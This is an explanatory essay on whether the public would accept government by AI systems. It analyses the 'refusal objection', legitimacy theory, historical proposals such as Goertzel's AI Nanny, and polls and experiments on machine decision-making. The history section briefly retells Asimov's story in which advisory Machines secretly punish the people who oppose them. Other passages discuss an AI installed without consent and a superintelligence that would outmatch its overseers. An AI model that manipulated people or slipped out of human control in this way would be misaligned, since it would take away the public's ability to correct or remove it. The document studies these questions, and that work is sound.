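# Would the public accept being governed by machines? Polls, experiments and the lessons of past moral change

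## What is the objection, and what would being governed by machines mean?

Under AI rule, an AI system, not a person, would have the final say over decisions that bind the public. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the late 1940s, when large electronic calculators were new. Supporters usually start by arguing that the people who govern know too little, quarrel too much and forget what their predecessors learned. Critics mostly answer that a machine has no right to rule, or that nobody could safely trust one with so much power. Another objection is that the public would refuse to be governed this way.

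This prediction is the refusal objection. In steps, it runs:

1. AI rule can begin, or at any rate can last, only if the public accepts it.
2. Most people today do not accept it.
3. They will go on refusing it, even as AI systems get better and more familiar.
4. Therefore AI rule will not happen, or will not last.

A common reply points to history. Most people once rejected democracy and racial equality too, and both are now ordinary. Spelled out, this argument from moral change is longer than it sounds:

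1. Most people once rejected democracy, and most people in many societies once rejected racial equality.
2. Both later became widely accepted norms.
3. So the fact that most people reject a norm now does not prove that they always will.
4. AI rule resembles democracy and racial equality in whatever made people change their minds about those.
5. Therefore people will come to accept AI rule.

The weak form of the reply stops at step 3 and concludes that present refusal does not show that people will never accept AI rule. The strong form goes on to step 5 and concludes that they will accept it. The two are easy to confuse, but the strong form requires far more support. The weak form is hard to deny but achieves little, because a single past reversal is enough to establish it. It answers an objector who says people will never accept AI rule, but one who says they probably won't accept it in this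 century can agree with it entirely.

The strong form of the argument requires the cases to be really alike, and it also relies on selected examples. Democracy and racial equality come to mind because most people came to accept them. A fair count would also include the proposals that most people rejected and still reject.

The history of opinion about democracy also doesn't address the objection's first premise. If a government or a company could install an AI ruler without asking anyone, public refusal might not matter much. Neither argument addresses whether AI rule would be good. Someone can believe that a wise machine would govern well and still expect voters to reject it, or expect voters to welcome AI rule and fear the result.

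### How much authority?

People who argue about machine government often have very different machines in mind, so it helps to rank the possibilities by how much power the AI system holds. A November 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, gives examples for most levels of this ranking. The highest level comes from *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a machine that would keep the whole planet under control.

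| Rung | Example | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An AI system summarises the public's comments on a proposed regulation | The officials who read the summary |
| Drafting | An AI system writes a bill | The legislators who vote on it |
| Bounded decisions with appeal | An automated speed camera catches a driver, who gets a fine | The court that hears the driver's challenge |
| Binding decisions | An AI arbiter weighs the evidence in a lawsuit and rules, with no judge above it | The AI system, under laws that people made and can change |
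| Final authority over law | The AI Nanny supervises humanity for up to 200 years | The AI system |

Only binding decisions and final authority over law count as AI rule. At lower levels of AI involvement, a person can still say no, though they may never do so. Schneier worries about automated enforcement against innocent people who cannot contest it because courts believe that "the computer is always right". If appeals always fail, the machine in effect makes the final decision, even where people have a formal right to appeal.

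In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", machines that officially only advise rule in practice. Four great Machines calculate plans for the world economy, and human managers may ignore their recommendations. Hardly anyone notices that the Machines allow for disobedience in their next calculation and arrange small career setbacks for members of a movement that opposes them.

Whether people can take the power back matters as much as the rung. Legislatures already hand monetary policy to central banks and constitutional disputes to courts, and few people call this tyranny. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that such delegation works because the legislature can monitor the body, judge its performance and revoke its powers. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would undermine all three, because it would understand them much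 better than they understood it. Delegation could then turn into guardianship, which means rule by those who supposedly know best, without the consent or control of the ruled. Rost's argument is about superintelligence, and it applies much less to the software in a benefits office.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on the experience of American regulatory agencies to argue that the benefits of delegating highly technical decisions disappear when Congress or the courts intervene too much. Similarly, the public may gain little from an AI system if it insists on checking everything the system decides.

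### Four kinds of acceptance

"The public accepts AI rule" can mean that people vote for it, obey it, believe it is rightful, or tell pollsters they support it.

A driver could support speed cameras and obey them, yet vote against them and not think their power rightful. She might tell a pollster that she favours cameras outside schools. If one caught her speeding, she might pay the fine to keep her licence, then vote in the next local election against the party promising more cameras, because she had been caught. She might also think it wrong for a machine to catch anybody when no police officer saw the offence.

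The distinction matters because the refusal objection is valid only if "accepts" means the same thing throughout. Polls showing that most people oppose AI rule would show a lack of stated support. To conclude that AI rule could not last, an objector must assume that governments depend on stated support, but plenty of unpopular governments have lasted for decades on obedience. The objector could instead use "accepts" to mean "obeys" throughout, but then opinion polls would no longer establish the second premise, and the objector would need evidence that people would disobey.

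The objector's more promising argument is that obedience eventually depends on people believing that their government is rightful. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people comply with authorities because they regard them and their procedures as proper, and not only because they like the results. If Tyler's finding carries over to machines, an AI government that nobody thought rightful would face resistance or have to spend heavily on force and surveillance. Research on human police forces and courts cannot rule out that a sufficiently powerful AI system might be able to afford both.

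### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the usual word for this belief. It has a normative sense, in which power is legitimate if it is rightful, and a descriptive sense, in which power is legitimate if the governed believe it is. The refusal objection is about the descriptive sense.

The German sociologist Max Weber made the descriptive sense standard in the early twentieth century. He thought that rulers can get obedience through fear, habit or self-interest, but that stable rule also rests on a belief that the ruler has a right to command. He named three grounds for this belief: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and legality, meaning that the ruler holds office and gives orders under proper rules. Legality is the obvious ground for an AI system, since a parliament could pass a law giving it power.

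David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought Weber's standard for legitimacy was too easy to meet. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he set three tests. Rulers must get and use power according to the rules, the rules must fit beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled must show their consent through actions such as voting or swearing allegiance. An AI system that took office under a valid statute would initially pass the first test, but it could fail the second if most people still believed that only humans should make law.

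Fritz Scharpf, a scholar of the European Union, sorted legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, and output legitimacy comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair, open and accountable procedures. Both used these terms partly as standards for judging institutions, but the terms can also describe three reasons a person might give for thinking a government rightful.

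The case for AI rule rests almost entirely on results, since supporters expect such a system to make fewer mistakes. Abiri doubts that this would be enough and says that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. He points to social media platforms, which gave people far more access to speech and audiences than before. People used them eagerly, yet many came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. The example shows that people can find a system useful and still not accept the authority of those who run it. It is a weaker guide to AI rule, because much of the anger was at companies that put profit first, and a public AI system might not provoke it.

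Input is the hard part, because on the top rung of the ladder the public has no say unless the AI system somehow bases its decisions on the public's own wishes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers such a system, "à la Multivac", after the giant computer in several of Asimov's stories. The paper argues against it, even though it might look more democratic than elections. Unlike a language model's reading of the collective will, a vote makes people's equality concrete and easy to see, because everyone can understand how votes are counted. People also can't hold the model responsible for its choices or rely on its explanations of them. The paper does raise the retort that people, too, invent flattering reasons for what they do.

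Designers may be able to do the most about throughput. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* recommends that AI systems with governing tasks give reasons, follow established procedures and respond to public comments, much as agencies must. Abiri similarly proposes rulebooks that ordinary people can read and an impartial review for anyone who objects to a decision. He also wants institutions that the public already recognises to make the rules for AI, which is an input measure. All these proposals keep people involved in some way, so they make AI authority easier to accept partly by moving it down the ladder.

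### A short history of the dispute

The question of whether the public would accept government by machines is as old as the idea itself. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher (reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, 2021). Dubarle had been reading *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines. He imagined a governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) that would collect information about production, markets and opinion and work out the best decision for the state. He suggested that it might make up for the failings of politicians, "for good or ill".

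Dubarle thought the machine was still some way off, and the obstacle he stressed was how people respond to it. He compared human affairs to a game whose rules change as the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. As far as he could judge, such a game could become stable only if most players did not understand what was going on and the informed ones exploited this, or if most players were willing to leave matters to a few leaders. This is close to the first premise of the refusal objection, but it adds that ignorance can take the place of acceptance. Mathieu Triclot's history of the article, *La machine à gouverner* (2010), calls it a dystopia at the birth of computing. Wiener discussed the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he warned against letting a machine decide our conduct unless we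 have first examined how it works and know that it will act on principles acceptable to us.

Goertzel's 2011 proposal for an AI Nanny is more detailed. He feared that technology would soon let small groups do catastrophic damage, and he wanted a guardian to keep things stable while humanity worked out what to do. The Nanny would be somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand over control within 200 years, to a more intelligent AI rather than to people.

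One complaint Goertzel had heard was simply that the idea is odious. He agreed, but replied that government is odious too and apparently necessary, and he challenged readers to name a realistic alternative that was less odious. The comparison is a good answer to someone who rejects the Nanny out of distaste alone, but it doesn't fully answer the refusal objection, because people who put up with government often do so on the understanding that they can change it. Goertzel saw two ways to set up a Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate, or one party could install it without asking everybody else's permission. The second hardly fits with a machine that avoids what majorities oppose. He ended by predicting that readers who dislike the idea now may enjoy it tremendously when it arrives. This is a brief version of the strong form of the reply, and he offered no historical evidence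 for it.

Steven James Bartlett (2016) took resistance more seriously in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*. He argued for AI government because people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, while a modern state has to deal with nearly 200 other countries and countless interacting problems. He observed that people have already given up control in finance, navigation and aviation with little protest, but he thought government would be harder. He expected "ingrained habit and human pride" to stand in the way, along with protest and false starts. Politics also gives people a group to belong to, the thrill of a contest and the belief that their opinions matter, which he thought they would find very hard to give up.

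Bartlett meant this as criticism of human nature, but it is one of the better reasons to expect refusal to last. If people value elections partly for the experience of taking part, a machine that governs well does not replace that experience. Bartlett compared this to the self-driving car, which some drivers resisted out of the same pride, but a self-driving car still goes where its passenger wants.

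People who oppose democracy do not necessarily support rule by AI. In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Ognjen Arandjelović hopes that AI can help people move from democracy to a mixed system in which the better informed have more power. Yet he firmly rejects letting AI systems without sentience make legislative decisions, because he thinks political choices involve value judgements that nobody can fully formalise. He adds that any admissible government must get its legitimacy from the people it governs.

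Schneier comes closest to the argument from moral change. In 2023 he wrote that some uses of AI that we "would never accept today might feel routine in a few years". A courtroom without a judge seems crazy, he said, but so did a car without a driver not long before. Because he said "might", this is the weak form of the argument, but he strongly hinted that people get used to things faster than they expect. Half a year later, in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, Schneier (2024) was more definite about the limits, saying that AI will not replace human politicians without a major cultural shift and serious changes in the law. He did expect politicians to depend on AI for much of what they say, and he thought the public would not mind, since it has long known that presidents do not write their own speeches.

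Goertzel compared AI rule with government, and Bartlett and Schneier compared it with driverless cars. Searches of the web and recent research papers found no text that compares it with democracy or racial equality. One may well exist, and the argument is a natural one to make in conversation.

In this literature, the history of racism is used to argue against AI rule. Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces how European and American thinkers used claims of superior intelligence to justify colonial conquest, slavery and racial hierarchy. Colonisers judged other peoples mentally inferior and therefore unfit to rule themselves. The usual case for AI rule is also that greater intelligence gives a right to govern, so the campaign for racial equality was in part a campaign against the same form of argument.

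## What do people say in opinion polls?

The refusal objection's second premise is that most people today do not accept AI rule. Opinion polls can test this premise for stated support, but they reveal much less about the other three kinds of acceptance. Since 2019, pollsters have found between 4% and 75% in favour of giving an AI system some kind of political power. Countries and age groups differ, but much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. One was about a few seats in parliament, and another was about control of the world's largest armies.

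### How the wording changes the answer

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology every year since 2019. *European Tech Insights 2019* reports a survey of 2,576 adults in eight countries, who were asked in January 2019 how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. (The figures for the eight countries average 29%, and the report does not explain the gap.) The university's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), presented this as a preference for AI over politicians. However, the question did not mention politicians, and someone who would let an AI system make some important decisions may still want a parliament to make the rest.

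Two years later the figure had apparently doubled. In January 2021 the university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China, and 51% of the Europeans were in favour. But the question in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* was a different one. It was about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving their seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Six countries appear in both surveys:

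| Country | 2019: AI makes important national decisions | 2021: an algorithm takes some seats in parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

In 2021, 40% of Americans and 75% of Chinese respondents were also in favour.

Spanish support rose by 40 points while British support did not change. The pandemic may have changed some minds, but the new wording is a more likely explanation. It let people support having fewer politicians, which is popular in some countries regardless of what happens to the seats. The question also included a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, and none of its four answers was "don't know".

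Other answers in the same 2021 survey support this reading. When IE University asked who should decide on people's welfare payments, only 30% of Europeans preferred AI to a human, even though the question began with the statement that AI is often more accurate. In Spain, 41% preferred AI. It would be odd to trust a machine to make laws but not to process a benefits claim, unless the first answer mostly reflected opinions of the lawmakers. The first question was also not about AI rule, since an algorithm with a minority of the seats would not have the final say. The university's press release nevertheless had the headline *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

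A more recent American poll tested a proposal much closer to AI rule. Rasmussen Reports, a polling company, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The pollsters asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Forty-one per cent would support this, 49% would oppose it and 10% were not sure. The full wording is in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025).

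Respondents first heard a short preamble. It mentioned significant advances in AI and people who want AI to have more influence in society, and added that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of government officials, agencies and politicians. Respondents who were annoyed with Congress therefore heard that many others were unhappy too, just before they could express that annoyance in their answers. The preamble did not mention the mistakes AI systems make or who would control this one.

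Pollsters usually measure such an effect with a split ballot, in which they ask a random half of the sample the question without the preamble and compare the answers. Rasmussen published no such comparison, so we don't know how many of the 41 points come from the preamble. The phrase "take power away" may even have had the opposite effect, since it sounds like a loss.

Two further questions had their own preambles. One began by describing dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, then proposed letting an AI system determine people's rights, including freedom of speech and religion. Thirty-six per cent were in favour and 56% against. The other began with the war in Ukraine and proposed that an AI system control all the world's largest militaries, with the aim of "reducing the number of people who die from war". Thirty-five per cent were in favour and 56% against. Opponents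 of the military proposal also felt more strongly, with 40% strongly against it and 15% strongly in favour.

The poll's sponsor had an interest in the result. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) discloses that the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, paid for the poll. The published results also carry the name of the website StoppingSocialism.com. Donald Kendal, who runs the Heartland centre involved, called the results stunning and saw in them an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. Heartland was plainly warning about young voters' support for AI rule, and a high number made the warning stronger. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a good reason to read the questions before quoting the headline. Even allowing generously for the effect of the preamble, the poll suggests that a sizeable minority of young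 American voters will say yes to an extreme proposal.

A poll's preamble can also describe something different from the subject of its question. On 19 June 2024 YouGov (2024) told 4,177 British adults about a candidate for mayor in Wyoming who had promised to leave all his decisions to an AI bot. It then asked only whether politicians would be wise to use AI as an aid when they make decisions. Respondents who disliked the candidate's plan could easily have answered more negatively about this much milder use of AI.

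### Better decisions, and who should make them

The most useful polling for the refusal objection comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, because participants answered several related questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, runs the surveys. In the ninth round, reported in August 2026, 36.6% of the 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

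Far fewer wanted an AI system to have the power to decide. When asked how they would most like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI system that decides for them, and about half (49.7%) chose one that helps them understand the issues while they decide themselves. So roughly nine in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better still preferred some other arrangement, even if everyone in the 3.7% was among them.

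The 3.7% figure does not prove that the public would refuse AI rule, because only 8.4% chose a human who decides on their behalf, which is roughly what an elected representative does. If such a low figure showed that people will not accept a form of government, it would also show that they will not accept representative democracy. Most participants seem to have rejected handing over decisions to anyone, but people who say this in a survey may still live contentedly under a city council.

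Two other questions in the same round provide better evidence for the objection. They asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. 65.8% still answered that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% that it should never set a criminal sentence. Most participants therefore had an objection that greater accuracy would not remove. Participants in every demographic group widely endorsed an explanation based on input legitimacy rather than better results, namely that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected by them.

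The remaining third did not answer "never", but that doesn't mean they wanted AI to make the rules. People also find it hard to suppose something they don't believe. A participant who thinks that AI systems make things up may have answered with that in mind, regardless of what she was asked to assume.

The belief that AI could decide better has not become more common. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reported that agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025. Across the three rounds that asked the question, 38% agreed, according to a footnote in the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. Each round had about 1,000 participants, and chance alone can move the result from a random sample of that size by three points either way. A year later the figure was 36.6%. The comparison is a little rough, because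 the project referred to "government representatives" in most of its 2025 reports and to "elected representatives" in 2026, but it shows no sign of a rise. AI systems improved a great deal over those months, so this result counts against the idea that better AI will quickly win people over.

The project has also published a much higher figure, 58%, for two different claims. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), says that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

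The first claim is wrong. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article about the fourth round, treats trust and better decisions as separate questions. In that round, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. On the question about better decisions, 38% agreed. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two trust figures. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's own longer summary of the year, has the same 58% for trust in chatbots but puts agreement about better decisions at 37%. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, also gives 37%.

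The second claim is closer to the truth but still imprecise. The 58% is the share who trust a chatbot, and the comparison with officials comes from a second question. Some people presumably trust both. If everybody who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30% would trust a chatbot without trusting officials. The mix-up matters because one version implies that a majority think AI would govern better, when a little over a third do. Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is also a small commitment when the chatbot has no power over anybody.

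### Keeping people in charge

Many polls offer only a choice between a human and a machine. When IE University added a middle option, most of the apparent support for machine decisions moved to it. Its *European Tech Insights 2024* asked people in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision. The options were a fully automatic system, AI with some human supervision, or no AI.

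| Decision | Fully automatic | AI with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

The university added the first two columns together and reported that 58.6% of Europeans trust AI to decide who gets welfare. Only 12.4% would let it do so alone. Support for automatic decisions falls steadily from job matching to parole, where a mistake can keep someone in prison. Even a fully automatic welfare office would fall well short of AI rule if claimants could appeal to a court. Most respondents (86.5%) also thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these services.

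*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan. In both countries, people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

Most people still want a human involved when pollsters tell them the machine is better. In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* asked 3,010 adults in ten countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, and 90.3% chose the human. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March about an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than people. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14% wanted a human alone and 81% wanted both.

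These questions are about bosses and doctors, not governments, but they show how a middle option can hide a trade-off. Survey respondents can easily ask for both a human and a machine to read a scan because they give up nothing by doing so. In practice, a second reader takes time and money, and a supervisor who overrules a more accurate machine will sometimes make things worse. The boss question had no middle option, and respondents gave up a stated benefit to keep a person in charge. That makes it the stronger evidence, although a flawless boss may also sound frightening or unbelievable.

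The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the broadest recent poll on human control of AI ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. About eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

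Taken at face value, this result suggests that the public would reject AI rule, at least if AI had final authority over law. Few people could want AI firmly under human control and also want it to have the last word on everything. But respondents were asked only how important human control was, not what they would give up for it. It is hard to call human control unimportant when the alternative sounds like a machine that has escaped, and one of the people the reporters interviewed mentioned the film *Terminator*. Someone with that worry could still accept an AI arbiter that decides lawsuits under human laws. The poll is therefore strongest as evidence that people would oppose an AI system that nobody could remove.

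### Who answered

The AP-NORC result also deserves more weight because of how NORC finds its respondents. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), NORC picks households for its survey panel at random from a list that covers about 97% of American homes, then contacts them by post, email, telephone and in person. Each household on the list has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how much the sample is likely to differ from the country as a whole.

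Most of the other polls used panels that people join themselves. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* explains that, for its survey, the firm Netquest and its partners recruited panel members through social media, direct mail and referrals, and gave them small rewards for each survey. The sample matched the population by age and sex, but not necessarily in attitudes to technology, and people who fill in online questionnaires for rewards are probably more at ease with computers than other people. If so, these surveys overstate support for AI in government, though nobody has measured by how much. The country figures are also rough, because with around 250 people per country, even a perfectly random sample could easily be six percentage points out in either direction.

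The Global Dialogues have a similar weakness on a larger scale. Participants come through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. It sets quotas for each region of the world by population, but in regions where it has few members, it accepts people from any country there, first come, first served. In the August 2026 round, 67% of participants were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project has called its sample representative of the globe, but the newer report describes the survey more cautiously, as "not a nationally representative opinion poll". The finding that 36.6% of participants think AI could govern better than their representatives should therefore not be generalized to humanity as a whole.

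The sessions also differ from ordinary polls. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, people spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing an issue on an online platform, where they can read and vote on one another's views. Their answers may therefore be better considered than a quick reply to a pollster, but also less typical of the wider public. Comparisons within a round are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a sample that leans towards keen users of technology probably inflates both the 36.6% and the 3.7% but does not easily explain why one is about ten times the other.

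Age matters most in interpreting the Heartland poll, which left out everyone over 39, because older people are usually less keen on machine authority. In the 2021 European survey, more than 60% of those aged 25 to 34 liked the idea of algorithms in parliament, while most people over 55 opposed it. In 2024, IE University asked whether people would trust an AI app to vote for them, and 34.8% of those aged 18 to 24 said they would, compared with 8.8% of those over 65. A poll of all American voters would therefore probably have found less than 41% support for Heartland's proposal. An age gap on its own does not show where opinion is heading, because people may change their minds as they get older. Young people also have concerns about AI, and in the AP-NORC poll those under 30 were more worried about it than those over 60.

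### Imagined governments and real consent

All these pollsters asked people about a kind of government they had never lived under. A voter who agrees that an advanced AI system should control most policy has to imagine that system. She may picture a neutral calculator that ends corruption, while the next respondent pictures a product of a company he dislikes. Neither has heard the other side's campaign or thought about what happens when the machine closes the local hospital. People often make up an answer to such a question on the spot, and the same person can answer differently when the wording changes. Some opponents who say "never" to an AI lawmaker have thought about it for only a few seconds too.

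Hypothetical questions can still show that an idea is not unthinkable, as the Heartland poll does fairly well. They can also show which uses of AI people find worse than others, since someone needs only a rough idea of parole decisions and tax returns to find AI worse for the first than for the second. They are poor at predicting the result of a referendum on AI rule, and worse at predicting whether people would obey whichever side won.

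Poll answers about AI's competence also don't show that people would consent to be governed by it. Someone who agrees that AI could make better decisions than their representatives is predicting the quality of its decisions, and the comparison sets a low standard when only 28% trust elected officials to act in their interests. Consent means giving someone authority, usually on terms, and accepting decisions one dislikes. A man may think his sister would invest his savings better than he does and still not want her to have the password. He may want to learn from his own mistakes or keep the power to change his mind, or he may just think the money is his.

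The polls fit this distinction. In the Global Dialogues, more than a third of respondents believe AI would make better decisions, but about one in 27 wants it to make them, and two-thirds would rule it out for general laws however accurate it became. The refusal objection is therefore right about stated support in most of these surveys. The exceptions are Spain, Italy, France and above all China in 2021, on a question that fell short of AI rule. A supporter of AI rule can fairly reply that respondents were judging a machine they had only imagined. Controlled experiments can get closer to how people would react to a real one, because researchers can change one feature of a decision at a time and see whether people accept it.

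## What do experiments show about why people accept or reject machine decisions?

Experimenters usually give participants a short description of a decision, called a vignette, and randomly vary one detail, such as whether a politician or an AI system makes the decision. Participants only read about the decision, so most of these experiments measure what people think of it rather than whether they would obey it.

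### The same budget, decided in three ways

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment with 572 people in Germany. Everyone read a text of about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget and saw the same chart of how it divides the money. In one version of the text, EU politicians decided the budget alone. In another, an AI system decided it alone, using all available data to get the best result. In the third, the AI system proposed a budget and politicians passed it.

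Participants then scored the process from 1 to 5 on input, throughput and output legitimacy, with output covering whether the process would achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision. The AI system scored lowest on every measure when it decided alone. Starke and Lünich had expected it to score higher than the politicians on output, because people tend to think of computers as accurate and objective. All three groups saw the same budget, so participants can't have been objecting to the AI system's spending choices.

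The politicians' average score for input legitimacy was only 1.90, and the AI system scored even lower. But participants had just learned that a machine would set the budget alone when they were asked whether people like them could influence the process, so "no" was the correct answer whether or not they minded. The AI system's lower scores for fairness and acceptance are better evidence that they did mind.

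Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked similar questions about a more urgent problem, choosing sites for new wind turbines. In the summer of 2022 they surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Some participants read that a citizens' council would pick possible sites. Others read that an AI system would pick them, using data that included local attitudes. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision.

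The table gives the difference in average score between the version with AI and the version without it.

| Measure | EU budget: AI decides alone | EU budget: AI proposes, politicians decide | Wind sites: AI proposes, officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| The procedure is fair | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| The goals will be achieved | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
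| I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

The differences smaller than 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but the larger ones probably are not. So when people make the final decision, the AI system's disadvantage almost disappears, except on having a say. The wind experiment was large enough that it is unlikely to have missed a big difference in fairness, since its margin of error runs from about 0.09 points in the AI system's favour to 0.11 points against it.

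Even the gap on having a say partly reflects the choice of a citizens' council as the comparison. A council lets residents discuss the sites in person, which ordinary planning offices rarely do, and Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if they had compared the AI system with an ordinary office. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it supports giving AI an advisory role but does not test AI rule.

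Lünich and colleagues also tested whether an emergency makes people more willing to accept AI. Half of the participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister, who called energy a weapon. The quotation made no detectable difference to how legitimate they found either process. This is weak evidence that a crisis would not increase acceptance, because Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier and participants who had not seen the quotation were already thinking about security.

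British respondents also preferred AI to advise politicians, experts and citizens rather than decide by itself. In the three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024), they wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than any of these groups, and were more willing to accept it where a decision was not ideologically charged.

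### Losing control

A person with the final say may reassure people because that person can explain the decision, reverse it, or do the job if the machine fails. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these reasons separately in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Their 1,198 British participants each answered questions about three vignettes, on tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail.

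Each vignette came in one of five versions. In one, human officials did the work as they do now. In another, AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three described the same benefits but added a paragraph about a problem:

- **Dependency:** the government loses the staff and skills to do the work without AI.
- **Weak appeal:** people may be unable to challenge the AI system's decisions fully.
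- **Opacity:** nobody can easily see how the system decides or what it does with personal data.

Participants trusted the government more when they read only about the AI system's benefits than when they read about human officials (3.71 points compared with 3.21). One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a story about efficient service was likely to raise the score. But participants who read only about the benefits also felt that they had less control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, even though they had read nothing bad about the system.

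Reading a paragraph about any one of the three problems lowered trust by more than it had risen. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 points with human officials to about 5.4, and roughly two-thirds of participants now wanted the state to use less AI. The three problems had almost the same effect, so the experiment does not show that one matters more than the others, and people may simply have reacted to bad news.

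The comparison was also biased against AI, because no participant read about human officials who lose files, give no reasons or take two years to hear an appeal. If Wuttke and colleagues had added a paragraph about such failings to the human version, trust might have fallen there too. The experiment shows that people dislike power they cannot question or take back, but it can't show that they dislike it more when a machine holds it.

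Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works well, and people turn against it when they learn what they have given up. If the researchers are right, familiarity could make people less willing to accept AI rule, contrary to the argument from moral change. However, a paragraph that participants read in half a minute is a poor substitute for years of experience. People who had used an AI tax office for a decade might not care that appeals were difficult, because they had never needed one.

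### When people choose the machine

In some experiments, most people prefer the machine. In an online experiment on redistributing money between participants, *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested whether people would prefer an algorithm to a human because it is impartial. More than 60% preferred the algorithm, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, published by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022). The researchers gave the human a possible ground for discriminating between participants, but concern about such bias did not seem to explain the preference.

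After participants learned the decisions, they rated those made by humans more favourably than those made by machines. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and whether the split matched their idea of fairness. They also tolerated splits based on other recognisable principles of fairness, but not splits that followed no such principle.

A voter could similarly choose an AI government, then resent its first budget and doubt that its decisions were right. The experiment is only a small-scale version of this, because the algorithm divided some money once and had no further power over anyone.

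American consumers also preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of everyday decisions about themselves, according to the law article *Worse Than Human?* (2022). Cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choice. We would expect this if people treat a decision as a service. Someone who wants a quick answer on a loan may not care who gives it, but a law also binds people who never asked for it.

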